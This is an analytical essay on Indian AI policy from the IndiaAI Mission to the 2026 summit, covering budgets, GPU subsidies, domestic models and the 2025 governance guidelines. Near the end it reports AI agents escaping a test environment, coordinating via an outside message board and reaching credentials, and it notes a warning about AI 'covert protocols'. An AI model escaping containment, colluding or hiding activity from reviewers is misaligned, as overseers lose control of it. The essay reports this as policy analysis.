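# How Indian officials framed AI, from the IndiaAI Mission to the 2026 AI Impact Summit

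## Who speaks for India on AI, and what counts as mentioning AGI

Indian policy on artificial intelligence (AI) took its present shape between March 2024, when the Cabinet approved the five-year IndiaAI Mission, and February 2026, when New Delhi hosted the AI Impact Summit, the fourth in a series of international meetings on the technology. Officials talked about AI often in those two years, mostly about cheap computing power for researchers and start-ups, models built in India, and uses in farming, medicine, schools and public offices. This is a development framing, in which AI is chiefly a means to growth, public services and inclusion.

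*World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026), published in TIME, reported two forecasts made at the New Delhi summit. Sam Altman of OpenAI said early forms of superintelligence were perhaps a couple of years away, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said artificial general intelligence (AGI) could come within five years. The IndiaAI Mission runs to 2029, so if Altman is roughly right, officials will still be spending its money when the first such systems appear. What did the Indian government say about that prospect?

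Speeches, budgets and reports are public, so we can check whether the Indian government has mentioned AGI. The answer depends on who counts as the government and what counts as a mention.

### AGI, superintelligence and frontier risk

AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions vary. In the Hindustan Times, *Not in AGI race, sovereignty is our aim* (Sharma, 2026) describes it as a hypothetical system that can perform any intellectual task a human can, which is a much harder standard to meet. An official using that standard could sincerely call AGI remote while expecting machines to take over most office work within a few years.

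NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, gave a much looser definition in its *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2018. The paper describes general AI as AI that people can use for a wide range of tasks in a wide range of environments. The general-purpose chatbots of 2026 arguably meet that description, so speakers who define the term should be judged by their own definition.

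Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models that count change as better ones appear. Frontier risk is the risk of severe harm from such models, for instance if they help someone carry out a biological or cyber attack, or if people lose control of them. Deepfakes, fraud and biased decisions do plenty of damage but don't count as frontier risk, because cheap and fairly weak models can cause them.

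AI can pose frontier risks without being AGI. A model might help someone make a pathogen while failing at much of an ordinary clerk's work, and a minister might worry about that model and still think AGI is a fantasy. An official's silence about AGI therefore doesn't show whether they take severe risks seriously, and the two questions need separate answers.

### The officials and their powers

Prime Minister Narendra Modi heads the Cabinet that approved the Mission and also chairs NITI Aayog, and the government adopts his phrases. At a press briefing on 20 February 2026, the IT minister credited Modi with the vision of "Manav AI" (*manav* is Hindi for human), meaning AI of, by and for humans, and said that nearly every minister he had met agreed with it (transcript in Digital Watch, *Press Briefing by HMIT Ashwani Vaishnav on AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). Modi's speeches are therefore the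 best evidence of doctrine, though not a good source of technical detail.

That IT minister is Ashwini Vaishnaw, who runs the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY). He is also responsible for railways and for information and broadcasting, according to IANS's *Govt considers pilot AI data trust at IIT Hyderabad* (2026). He answers for AI policy in Parliament, where a written reply commits the government more firmly than a remark at a conference does. In April 2023 he told the lower house in writing that the government was not considering a law to regulate the growth of AI, according to Business Standard. By October 2026 he had changed his position and was promising a consultation paper on regulation, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). He still held the post that November, when he repeated the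 aim of making India the world's capital for AI applications, as reported in Rediff's *Union Minister Vaishnaw* (2026).

S. Krishnan is the ministry's secretary, which in India means its most senior career civil servant. Digital India's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 to focus on ‘Democratizing AI’* describes the press conference he chaired, at which officials set out the summit's plan. In July 2026 he said the government's attitude to AI had been "extremely positive" from the start (The Pioneer, *Skilling vital in India’s goal of becoming AI solutions capital*, 2026). Civil servants do not usually give personal views on such matters, so it seems fair to read his remarks as the ministry's position.

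Abhishek Singh, an additional secretary in the ministry who ranked below Krishnan, was chief executive of the IndiaAI Mission throughout the run-up to the summit and spoke in that role. According to his biography at the International Institute of Communications, he also headed the National Informatics Centre, the government's in-house technology agency, and his duties included Bhashini, the government's language-translation programme. Business Today (2026) reported that a Cabinet committee transferred him to the National Testing Agency, an examinations body, by an order of 31 March 2026. Saurabh Vijay had taken over the Mission by early June, according to Asianet Newsable (2026).

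The Finance Ministry also speaks on AI. Its Chief Economic Adviser, V. Anantha Nageswaran, leads the economists who write the Economic Survey, an annual report that the finance minister lays before Parliament just ahead of the budget. As an adviser, he does not set AI policy or run the Mission, which probably gives him more room to speculate than a minister has.

NITI Aayog, which replaced the old Planning Commission in 2015, also advises without making rules. It issued its 2018 strategy as a discussion paper and deliberately left out how to carry out or pay for the proposals. Still, its publications can have strong political backing. Construction World's *NITI Aayog Launches AI Roadmap and Frontier Tech Repository* reports that the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, unveiled NITI Aayog's 2025 AI roadmap with Vaishnaw and Krishnan beside her.

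A passage about AGI would mean something different in a Cabinet decision, which commits money, than in a chapter of the Survey, which doesn't commit anyone to anything.

### "AI for All", 2018

The inclusion language predates the Mission by almost six years. In the 2018–19 budget speech, the finance minister told NITI Aayog to set up a national programme on AI, and the strategy followed in June 2018 under the slogan #AIforAll.

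The National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence, written by Arnab Kumar and colleagues at NITI Aayog, makes an economic argument for where government should step in. Banks and manufacturers were already adopting AI because it was profitable. In other sectors, the benefit to society far exceeded what a private investor could hope to earn, so companies left to themselves would do too little. The strategy therefore concentrates on five sectors: healthcare, agriculture, education, smart cities and infrastructure, and transport. It quotes an Accenture estimate that AI could add 1.3 percentage points to India's annual growth rate by 2035, but says that policy should be guided by social good rather than maximum growth. It also accepts that India was some distance from producing pioneering AI of its own. It proposes to use the latecomer's advantage by adapting technology from elsewhere to Indian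 needs and then offering the results to other developing countries, which would make India the "garage" for 40 per cent of the world.

The same document also discusses general AI and superintelligence, though this is less well remembered. A short technical primer distinguishes narrow AI, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, from general AI, and reports that most experts thought general AI was a long way off. That was a fair summary of expert opinion in 2018.

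The primer ties superintelligence to consciousness, a flaw that affects what counts as mentioning AGI. It defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence and is both general and "strong", meaning that it has a conscious, subjective mind. By this definition, a machine that out-thought every living scientist but had no inner experience would not be superintelligent. The primer later argues that AI is best seen as an enhancement to existing processes, because it can do only the tasks it has been trained for and because human-like consciousness is many years away. The first reason was a good one at the time, but it no longer held by 2026, when a single model could handle tasks for which nobody had specifically trained it. The second is irrelevant, because whether AI can replace a process depends on what it can do, not on whether it is conscious.

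The executive summary presents AI ethics as a matter of fairness, accountability, transparency and data privacy. It does not mention weapons or loss of control.

Later officials kept the slogan. In a 2023 reply to Parliament, Vaishnaw cited a series of NITI Aayog papers called "Responsible AI for All". NITI Aayog's *AI for Viksit Bharat* (2025), the roadmap that Sitharaman launched, emphasises growth more. It argues that India must reach 8 per cent annual growth to become a developed country (*Viksit Bharat*), and that AI can be the decisive lever. The parliamentary Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026) treats the 2018 strategy as the point when AI became a national priority and puts "AI for All" at the core of the government's approach. During the summit, Perrigo saw government posters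 around Delhi saying that for India, AI stood for "ALL INCLUSIVE".

The emphasis shifted from social good towards growth, but the later framing fairly clearly derives from the 2018 document. It is much less clear whether anyone in government returned to the other half of that document and revised its judgement that general AI was far away.

I think a country that adapts other people's models still needs an opinion on the matter, because depending on foreign models leaves it more exposed to what those models become. *India's AI Gambit* (Waslekar, Futehally and Kutty, 2026), a paper from the Strategic Foresight Group in Mumbai, expresses a similar worry.

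According to one account, the Americans and Chinese driving the race fear that humans will lose sovereignty to machines, while Indian policymakers worry about foreign suppliers undermining national sovereignty. This contrast is too simple, since plenty of investors seem to have neither fear, but it explains how an official could think a lot about dependence on foreign AI and very little about AGI.

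### Four summits

The international AI summits initially focused on severe risks. At Britain's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including India, and the European Union signed a declaration warning of serious, even catastrophic, harm from the most capable models. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks for their frontier models. France, with India as co-chair, renamed the February 2025 meeting in Paris the AI Action Summit and devoted much of it to investment and public-interest uses. India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 under the tagline "Welfare for all, Happiness of all", and the summit's declaration moved further from the wording of the Bletchley text.

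Nidhi Singh (2026), a researcher at the think tank Carnegie India, credits the New Delhi summit with establishing that spreading AI's benefits is a legitimate basis for global cooperation, rather than something to take up after governments have dealt with safety. That still leaves the question of what became of safety, which the Indian government already knew about because it had signed the Bletchley Declaration well before it began planning its own summit.

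### The test

Four questions apply to every case, whether it is a speech, a budget or a set of guidelines:

1. Does the speaker name AGI or superintelligence?
2. Failing that, does the speaker allude to machines that match or surpass people?
3. Does the speaker give a date for this, or accept somebody else's?
4. Does the speaker base a policy on it?

Explicit use of the term AGI is the easiest kind of mention to check and the least informative. In his interview with Sharma in February 2026, Abhishek Singh named AGI only to say that India was not in the race for it and that the priority was systems that work for a whole population. This is a clear mention, and it supports a policy of not competing. But that policy is compatible with any view about when someone else will build AGI, and the quoted remark gives no date for AGI and no plan for what to do after it arrives.

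Allusions to AGI need a stricter rule, because otherwise nearly any statement about AI would count. At the launch of the 2025 roadmap, Vaishnaw said that AI would fundamentally transform work and life. Electricity did that too, and the 2018 strategy borrows a comparison between the two. A statement therefore counts as an allusion to AGI only if it would not be equally true of electricity. One about machines thinking better than the people they work for would qualify.

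An official counts as accepting Hassabis's date for AGI only if they repeat it with approval or reason from it; sharing a stage with him is not enough. In policy, the relevant evidence is money, a rule or an institution that would make little sense unless its designers thought very capable AI was coming. Such a policy would be stronger evidence of concern than any number of passing mentions, even if it never used the term AGI.

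Mentions of frontier risk need a separate tally, for the reason already given.

### What silence can show

An official who fails all four parts may still have thought about AGI, or even believe in it. Ministers who expected AGI by 2030 might keep quiet because they had no answer for the millions of Indians who work in software and call centres, or because a summit full of investors seemed the wrong place to raise it. They might also leave the subject to the security services, who publish little.

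Ignorance is an unlikely explanation, because people in Delhi were already discussing the subject. In December 2025 Rudra Chaudhuri, the director of Carnegie India, said that discussion in the United States and China often centred on superintelligence, while India looked to farmers, patients and students (Lokmat Times, 2025). A month later Waslekar and colleagues recommended that India's National Security Council rehearse scenarios involving AI-enabled bioweapons. Pankaj Saran, a former ambassador who convenes the research group NatStrat, wrote the foreword, which cited the public call for a ban on developing superintelligence. None of these people spoke for the government, but they were not remote from it. If the council did take up the recommendation, there is no reason to expect that it would have said so publicly.

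How much we can infer from an official's silence on AGI also depends on the occasion. Nobody expects a forecast of AGI in a table of spending, so its absence there means very little. Its absence from a minister's reply to a direct question about AGI would mean much more, but it would still show only what the minister was willing to say in public. What ministers say in public matters because state governments, companies and students choosing a degree have only those statements to plan by.

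## The IndiaAI Mission's budget, public compute and domestic models

The IndiaAI Mission has a five-year budget of ₹10,371.92 crore, about $1.25 billion at the exchange rate when the Cabinet approved it on 7 March 2024. IndiaAI, a unit of the government's Digital India Corporation, runs the Mission. Its budget is a sensible place to look for signs that anyone in government was basing policy on the arrival of AGI, because planners had to put a price on each thing they wanted. *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), a written reply from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology to the upper house of Parliament, gives the split. The shares in the last column are calculated from its figures and add up to slightly less than 100 because of rounding.

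| Part of the Mission | What it pays for | ₹ crore | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute Capacity | Access to GPUs | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation Centre | Foundation models built in India | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Startup Financing | Support for AI start-ups | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| FutureSkills | Fellowships, and teaching labs in smaller cities | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Application Development Initiative | AI tools for public problems | 689.05 | 6.6% |
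| Datasets Platform | Public-sector data made ready for AI | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Safe and Trusted AI | Tools, checklists and guidelines | 20.46 | 0.2% |
| Overheads and contingency | Administration | 102.69 | 1.0% |
| Total | | 10,371.92 | 100% |

The ministry later gave the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology a list of what this money should produce. It promised foundation models with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and at least 10,000 GPUs. It also promised 25 applied projects, data teams in 50 ministries and departments, finance for 1,050 start-ups, support for 5,000 students and researchers, and 200 teaching labs. For safety, it promised tools and checklists but did not say how many or what they should achieve.

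### What the safety money bought

The safety budget is 1/223 of the compute budget and a fifth of the overheads budget. IndiaAI asked for proposals on ten themes, received more than 2,000 responses and had chosen eight projects by December 2024.

Three of the eight projects deal with bias. The Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) in Roorkee is generating synthetic data to correct skewed datasets, and has an early method for balancing training data by category and by sensitive personal attributes. The National Institute of Technology in Raipur is working on bias in healthcare systems. IIIT Delhi, a technical university, and the government's Telecommunication Engineering Centre are building tools to measure a model's fairness.

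A group that includes IIT Delhi works on machine learning that protects personal data. The Defence Institute of Advanced Technology in Pune and a company called Mindgraph are trying to build AI for security that is explainable and protects privacy. Civic Data Labs is writing ParakhAI, open-source software that lets outsiders take part in auditing algorithms. IIT Jodhpur studies machine unlearning, which means removing particular things a trained model has learned. Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham, a private university, runs Track-LLM, a project on transparency and risk assessment for large language models, the kind behind chatbots.

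None of these projects has biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control in its title or theme. The Jodhpur and Amrita projects come closest. Unlearning could remove dangerous knowledge from a model, but it is just as useful for deleting personal data, and "risk assessment" could cover almost anything. Researchers in Jodhpur may well have pathogens in mind, but nothing in the official descriptions indicates this.

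IndiaAI opened a second call in December 2024, which drew 420 applications. Its themes were watermarking, ethical frameworks, deepfake detection, risk assessment and stress testing. The ministry described stress testing, the theme that sounds most like foreign laboratories' work on frontier models, as checking how models perform in extreme scenarios so that people can trust them in critical uses. It tied risk assessment to public services. Both themes are concerned with systems that perform badly, and a test for unreliability could miss a frontier model that is capable enough to help somebody make a pathogen. The AI Safety Institute, which the government announced in early 2025, belongs to the same part of the Mission. After the announcement, the figure the ministry gave the committee was unchanged at ₹20.46 crore.

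The ratio of 1 to 223 between safety and compute is weaker evidence of the government's priorities than it seems. A government that cared a great deal about safety research would still spend far more on hardware if it also wanted to supply a whole country with computing power, because that many GPUs cost far more than research teams of a professor and four doctoral students. The ratio also depends on Nvidia's prices. A fairer comparison is with budget lines that mostly pay for people and software. The datasets platform gets nearly ten times as much as safety, applications 34 times and skills 43 times.

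The absolute size of the safety budget is more informative than any ratio. At the scheme's first average price of ₹115.85 per GPU-hour, the entire five-year budget would pay for about 200 GPUs for one year, leaving nothing for salaries. That is enough to support useful university research, but not to sustain a team that tests every new frontier model for dangerous abilities. Whoever set the figure in early 2024 was presumably not planning such a team.

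Other budgets may also fund work on AI risk, so the Mission's safety budget line can't be treated as the government's total spending on it. CERT-In, the ministry's computer emergency team, organised an exercise on AI-enabled cyberattacks with Southeast Asian countries in October 2024, outside the Mission's safety projects. The budget line still shows what the Mission's planners thought the Mission itself should cover.

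Critics of the split have also complained about data. In *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, Sahdev (2026) argues that a government should subsidise only what would not happen without it. He says that computing gets cheaper every year whether or not India pays for it, and that a GPU bought today will be nearly worthless in about eight years. He wants the emphasis on data because India's distinctive asset is its languages. The argument holds for any fixed level of ability, since a model as capable as today's will cost less to train next year. It is much weaker at the frontier, where the cost of training the best models has kept rising and a country that meant to compete could not wait for prices to fall. Sahdev's advice therefore suits a country that wants useful models at low cost and does not mind getting them late.

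### How the compute scheme works

Private data-centre companies own most of the GPUs the government advertises, and the IndiaAI Mission pays part of their customers' bills.

1. IndiaAI invites companies to offer GPU time and checks that they are technically able to supply it. The first call, in August 2024, drew 19 bidders, and ten qualified.
2. The lowest bid for each type of chip, known as the L1 rate, sets the price. The first round produced an average of ₹115.85 an hour, which the ministry put at 42 per cent below the market.
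3. Start-ups, small firms, universities, researchers, students and public bodies apply through an online portal, under a published policy on who is eligible.
4. The Mission pays up to 40 per cent of an eligible user's bill, and the user pays the rest.
5. Companies can offer more chips in later rounds, at the existing rate or below it.

Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) lists Jio Platforms, part of the Reliance group, Tata Communications and Yotta Data Services among the suppliers. Most of the chips in the first round came from Nvidia, including 12,896 H100s, a standard chip for training large models.

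Officials usually quote a price of under ₹65 per GPU-hour and compare it with more than ₹200 abroad. The discount is real, but some users pay more than ₹65. Business Standard gives an average L1 (lowest-bid) rate of about ₹115 after three rounds of bidding, and about ₹140 for an H100. The full 40 per cent subsidy reduces these to ₹69 and ₹84. The official figure probably reflects cheaper chips, which someone training a large model would be less likely to choose.

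The target was 10,000 GPUs, and companies offered 18,693 in the first round. Of these first-round GPUs, 14,461 had been installed when the ministry reported to the committee. After three rounds the total stood at 38,231 from 14 companies, and at the February 2026 summit the government said it would add another 20,000 within weeks. In a December 2025 document, the Press Information Bureau, the government's publicity office, described the 38,000 as capacity that India had "achieved".

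In March 2025 the Press Information Bureau described the first 18,693 GPUs as nearly nine times the capacity of DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose cheap and capable model had startled the industry that January. The comparison is misleading. It puts DeepSeek's capacity at about 2,000 GPUs, roughly the number the company said it had used together to train one model. India's 18,693 belonged to ten companies and were meant for hundreds of users. Training a large model takes thousands of chips working on the same calculation over very fast connections, which chips spread across rival companies' data centres cannot do.

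The government is also buying its own hardware. It plans a cluster of 3,000 next-generation GPUs for "sovereign and strategic" needs, and by August 2026 it had ordered a machine of about 1.1 exaflops (1.1 billion billion calculations a second) for a state data centre in Delhi. If the ministry was counting at the precision usual in AI training, the machine is about as powerful as a thousand H100s, which is enough for substantial research but far too little to train a frontier model.

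By early 2026, more than 270 users had registered, and the Mission had allocated subsidies worth about ₹1,085 crore. By that August, it had sanctioned 93.18 lakh (about 9.3 million) GPU-hours for 237 projects, according to a ministerial reply to the lower house reported in ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026).

The subsidy and GPU-hour figures do not match. Dividing the subsidy by the hours gives more than ₹1,160 per GPU-hour, ten times the average full price. The hours may exclude the organisations building foundation models, which need the most computing time. Or someone may have written "lakh" instead of "million". At 93.18 million hours, the subsidy would be ₹116 per hour, almost exactly the average rate. The lower figure would keep the 38,231 GPUs busy for ten days and the higher one for a little over three months, though the sanctioned hours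 may not all have been used.

In October 2026, a senior official told Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". One likely reason is that a start-up building a farming app on someone else's model has little need to rent H100s. The government responded by letting suppliers sell spare GPU time to customers anywhere in the world at commercial rates. It also changed the terms for the next 10,000 GPUs so that it would buy five years of GPU time from suppliers in advance and allocate it as people applied.

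Running 10,000 GPUs continuously for five years at ₹115 per GPU-hour would cost about ₹5,040 crore, more than the Mission's whole compute budget. Either officials intend to buy only part of that time, or they expect to recover much of the cost from users.

### Money budgeted and money spent

Weak demand also helps explain why the Mission has spent so little. For its first full financial year, 2024–25, the government allotted ₹552 crore and then cut this to ₹173 crore, according to Outlook Business' *IndiaAI Mission Sees Rs 2,000 Crore Allocation in Union Budget*. PRS, a research group that briefs members of Parliament, puts actual spending that year at ₹19 crore, which is less than the Mission's planned five-year budget for safety.

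In the next budget, the government allotted ₹2,000 crore for 2025–26, which it later cut to ₹800 crore. It allotted ₹1,000 crore for 2026–27. If the Mission spends all of the ₹800 crore and the ₹1,000 crore, it will have used about ₹1,819 crore in three years, or 17.5 per cent of its total budget. To use the rest by March 2029, it would have to spend nearly ₹4,300 crore a year, more than four times the 2026–27 allotment.

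The government also underspends on other technology, so underspending on AI does not by itself show that it has lost interest. ThePrint reported that its scheme for chip factories spent ₹638 crore of the ₹3,816 crore allocated for 2024–25. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) lists a general research fund whose 2025–26 allocation was cut from ₹20,000 crore to ₹3,000 crore in the revised estimates. New central government programmes start slowly, and the compute scheme has a particular reason to. Suppliers buy the hardware and the Mission mostly pays when somebody uses it, so the number of GPUs can rise steeply with little government spending.

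The division of spending among the seven parts is less clear. According to the website veda.ng, the ministry's reply to Parliament on 13 February 2026 lists how much each part was allocated but not how much each has spent. Nobody outside the ministry can therefore say how much of the ₹20.46 crore for safety has reached the eight projects.

### The model builders

IndiaAI invited proposals for foundation models on 30 January 2025, days after DeepSeek's success. It received 67 proposals in the first fortnight, about a third for large models and the rest for smaller, specialised ones in fields such as health, education and finance. The total eventually reached 506. The ministry's secretary told the committee that the assessors included professors of Indian origin at American universities as well as experts in India.

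Officials first chose four companies: Sarvam AI, Soket AI, Gnani AI and Gan AI. Eight more organisations followed: Avataar AI, GenLoop, Zentieq, Intellihealth, Shodh AI, Fractal Analytics, Tech Mahindra and BharatGen, a consortium led by IIT Bombay. The Standing Committee describes all twelve as start-ups, although Tech Mahindra is one of India's largest software exporters and BharatGen is an academic project that the Department of Science and Technology was already funding.

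The Mission offers chosen start-ups generous terms. It covers all the computing they need and can add further money worth up to a quarter of that cost. It gives 40 per cent of the compute support as a grant and takes equity in return for the other 60 per cent, at a valuation that later investors will set. The start-ups keep the intellectual property, so the government in effect becomes a small shareholder in several AI companies without owning any of their models. This is a looser arrangement than the term "sovereign model" suggests.

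The organisers showed some of the models at the February 2026 summit. By August, ANI reported, Sarvam AI had launched two language models, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, and a product called Indus. Gnani AI had launched a model that takes in speech and answers in speech, BharatGen a set of multilingual models, and Avataar AI a video generator. The number of selected proposals had risen to 20, of which 12 were for large models that handle several kinds of data and eight were for small language models.

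Sarvam's larger model slightly exceeds the Mission's target of 100 billion parameters, but size is a limited guide to quality. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, and a well-trained model of 2026 can do far more with fewer. Comparing Sarvam's model with foreign models of the same age would require test scores, including scores in each Indian language, since a multilingual model can still write poor Odia. ANI's account of the reply includes no such scores and does not list the languages BharatGen's models cover. The ministry had set a target for size but none for performance, so officials could report success without test results.

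### Reasons for building at home

Independence is the reason officials give most often. The Cabinet's announcement, *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI Mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem* (PMIndia, 2024), lists the Mission's purposes as "tech sovereignty", skilled jobs, social good and global competitiveness. In February 2025 ministers told the upper house, the Rajya Sabha (2025), that the Mission was one of several steps to develop "sovereign AI capabilities". The IT ministry told the committee that a few countries increasingly control both the models and the computing power, and that India should not be a passive consumer of what they make.

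The ministry told the committee that foreign developers had trained their models mostly on English, because English data was easy to obtain and they expected their customers to know the language. That left out the many Indians who don't know English. The Mission's models are supposed to cover the major Indian languages and to serve health, farming and government first.

Cost matters mainly for compute, where the subsidy is meant to let students and small firms do work that only rich companies could otherwise afford. Cost is also part of the ministry's argument that small models are enough for most purposes.

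The IndiaAI Mission's stated aims do not include AGI. The call for proposals asked for "state-of-the-art" models that meet global standards, and officials regularly say that India will be a global leader in AI. The most ambitious claim at the launch came from Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the ministry's junior minister, who said in the Press Information Bureau's *Cabinet Approves Over Rs 10,300 Crore for IndiaAI Mission* (2024) that the programme would make India's AI ecosystem "a force shaping the future of AI for India and for the world". None of these statements mentions machines that match human abilities or gives a date for them.

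Later budgets took the same approach. The finance minister mentioned AI about 11 times in her February 2026 speech but announced no large investment in frontier models, according to *When India's AI Ambitions Met Fiscal Reality* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026). In *#146 Budget Analysis*, hightechir reports that all of the mentions were about uses such as farming, schools and accessibility. It interprets India's approach as spreading the use of AI while leaving the most advanced models to American and Chinese laboratories.

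The omission of AGI is odd in one respect, because AGI would strengthen the government's best argument, the danger of depending on foreign models. An official who thought AGI likely within the Mission's five years would have good reason to cite it when asking for more money. Officials argued for sovereign models by citing the English bias of foreign ones and the concentration of chips in a few countries. Both problems already existed, and neither depends on AI becoming much more capable than it was in 2024.

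## The 2025 governance guidelines and the AI Safety Institute

In April 2023 the Indian government did not think it needed new rules for AI. Sridhar Vembu, the head of the software company Zoho, had just written to ministers asking for immediate action on AI, and an MP, Shyam Singh Yadav, asked whether the government planned any. Vaishnaw replied on 5 April that the government was "not considering bringing a law or regulating the growth of artificial intelligence", according to Inc42's *Despite Concerns And Risks, No Plans To Regulate AI*.

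He accepted that AI carried risks, including biased decisions, violations of privacy, opaque systems and doubt about who is responsible when AI systems cause harm (CIO Insider India's *The Government is not Considering any Law to Regulate the Growth*). He pointed out that the 2018 strategy had already raised these concerns. ChatGPT had been public for four months, and in a separate reply his junior minister, Chandrasekhar, said that it had made significant strides but that such models still faced many challenges (Deccan Herald's *Govt not considering to regulate AI growth*). Seven months later, India signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm.

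### How the guidelines came about

The government set up an advisory group on AI in 2023 under its Principal Scientific Adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood. A subcommittee wrote a draft report on governance, which the IT ministry opened to public comment on 6 January 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology released AI governance guidelines*. The ministry received more than 2,500 submissions. In July it appointed a new committee, chaired by IIT Madras professor Balaraman Ravindran, to rewrite the draft.

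Vaishnaw had softened a little by December 2024. PTI's *Modi Govt believes in democratising technology* (2024) reported that he told the lower house that month he was "open to the idea" of an AI law, but that it would need a lot of consensus.

Sood launched the guidelines on 5 November 2025 and summed up their spirit as "Do No Harm", according to News On AIR's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). The committee had changed the January draft significantly, according to a newspaper report reproduced in LexisNexis' *India’s new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025). MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) is a set of recommendations with no legal force. Four of the eleven people listed as working on it held posts at IndiaAI or advised it, including Abhishek Singh, IndiaAI's chief executive, so the people in charge of promoting AI had a large share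 in deciding how far to restrain it.

### Seven principles and no new law

The committee borrowed its seven principles, or *sutras*, from an August 2025 report on AI in finance by a Reserve Bank of India committee. They are trust, people first, innovation over restraint, fairness and equity, accountability, understandable systems, and safety together with resilience and sustainability. These principles don't transfer perfectly from finance, because a central bank supervises firms that need its licence and can order them to stop an activity, whereas no Indian regulator licenses the developers of general-purpose models.

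The third principle, which has attracted the most notice, states that "all other things being equal, responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint". Read literally, this is only a tie-breaker. A regulator could still hold back a dangerous model, because other things would then not be equal. But the condition is easily dropped, as it was in an explainer the Press Information Bureau published on the eve of the February 2026 summit, which listed among its key takeaways only that the guidelines put innovation over restraint.

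The committee concluded that India did not need a separate AI law "given the current assessment of risks". It argued mainly that existing laws already cover many of the harms. The Information Technology Act and the criminal code apply to impersonating someone with a deepfake, and the data protection act applies to training a model on personal data without consent. The committee also wanted each sector's regulator to govern the uses of AI, not the underlying technology, and it worried about burdening a young industry.

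An annex matches seven harms to the laws that cover them: sexual images of children, impersonation, misuse of personal data, misleading advertisements, breach of copyright, market manipulation and discrimination in hiring. The list, which the committee calls illustrative, is a good argument for relying on existing law for such harms, but none of the seven is a frontier risk. Criminal law presumably covers a person who uses AI to make a weapon, but only afterwards, and it does not require the developer to find out beforehand what the model can do. Regulating by sector has a similar weakness, because a general-purpose model has its dangerous abilities before anyone uses it in a bank or a hospital.

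The committee relied on voluntary commitments and a "techno-legal" approach instead of a law. Officials use the term for building legal requirements into software so that the system enforces them automatically. The committee's example is a consent system from the financial sector, which developers could adapt to control and record how personal data is used in training. The committee admitted that this would have only a limited role in governing a model's effects after training. That is a serious limitation for frontier risk, because the danger lies in what the trained model can do.

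The disagreement over severe risks is largely about what counts as evidence. The committee wanted India to assess risk from empirical evidence of harm, and proposed collecting it in a national database of AI incidents, with no penalties for those who report. This is sensible for deepfakes and biased hiring, which are common enough to measure and may take different forms in India than in Europe. It works badly for rare disasters, because the first one recorded could be the one the policy should have prevented.

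### Severe risks in the text

The guidelines give the four subjects that matter here very unequal treatment.

| Subject | Wording in the guidelines | Measures proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | "Loss of control over AI systems, which could disrupt public order and safety" | Human review at critical decisions, automatic cut-offs, monitoring, audit trails |
| Cyber misuse | "cyberattacks on critical infrastructure" | Incident reporting, threat detection, common standards |
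| Biological misuse | None | None |
| AGI or superintelligence | Neither term; some experts "speculate" that AI will outperform people in several fields | None specific; general foresight work |

The guidelines list loss of control fifth among six categories of risk. They also give it a short passage of its own, and their references include a report by the American research organisation RAND on emergency responses to loss-of-control incidents. In a discussion of foresight, the committee warned that advanced systems might create "covert protocols" or collaborate in ways that cause "disruptive loss of control". Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) later described a similar incident, in which AI agents escaped a test environment, coordinated through an outside message board and reached credentials linked to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

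The committee gave high-speed share trading as an example of a case where no human can react in time and an automatic circuit breaker is needed. Elsewhere, it wanted people to be able to review or override an AI system's output before it does harm. These measures would help with a fast system that makes mistakes, but they would do much less about agents that conceal their activity, because reviewers see only what is put to them for a decision. The measures also apply to systems in use, and the Hugging Face agents were still being tested.

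Still, the recommendation is firmly worded. It is the only one of the six in the chapter on risk mitigation that begins with "require", and in it the committee called for human oversight "especially in sensitive sectors involving critical infrastructure". But the committee did not say who should impose the requirement. Neither its action plan of short-, medium- and long-term tasks nor its practical advice to industry includes it. The ten-point overview at the front of the document also omits loss of control, though it lists the other five categories of risk.

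The committee gave cyberattacks more practical attention. It wanted the incident database to include classified intelligence on AI-enabled attacks. Under binding rules in place since 2022, CERT-In also requires organisations to report cyber incidents within six hours and keep their logs for 180 days. These rules apply to AI systems on cloud platforms or in critical infrastructure, so existing law addresses cyberattacks more fully than any other severe risk.

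The committee mentioned biotechnology only in a comparison, as one of several dual-use technologies alongside nuclear energy and electricity. It did not discuss AI that helps someone make a pathogen. The idea was known in Delhi, and two months later Waslekar and colleagues wrote that some models had shown a tendency to synthesise chemical and biological weapons, and that terrorists might use them. They also thought India could demand responsible behaviour from the leading AI companies, because it supplies so many of their customers and so much of their talent and data.

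The guidelines do not mention AGI or superintelligence by name, and their 28-term glossary has no entry for either or for frontier models. But the introduction clearly alludes to them when it mentions experts who "speculate" that within ten years AI will do better than people at science, creative work and communication. It then includes the question, "If that is a real possibility, what does it mean for AI governance?"

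This would not be equally true of electricity, so it counts as an allusion to AGI. It also includes a date, which the committee reported without accepting. The word "speculate" is dismissive of the source in the footnote, a survey of AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues published in January 2024.

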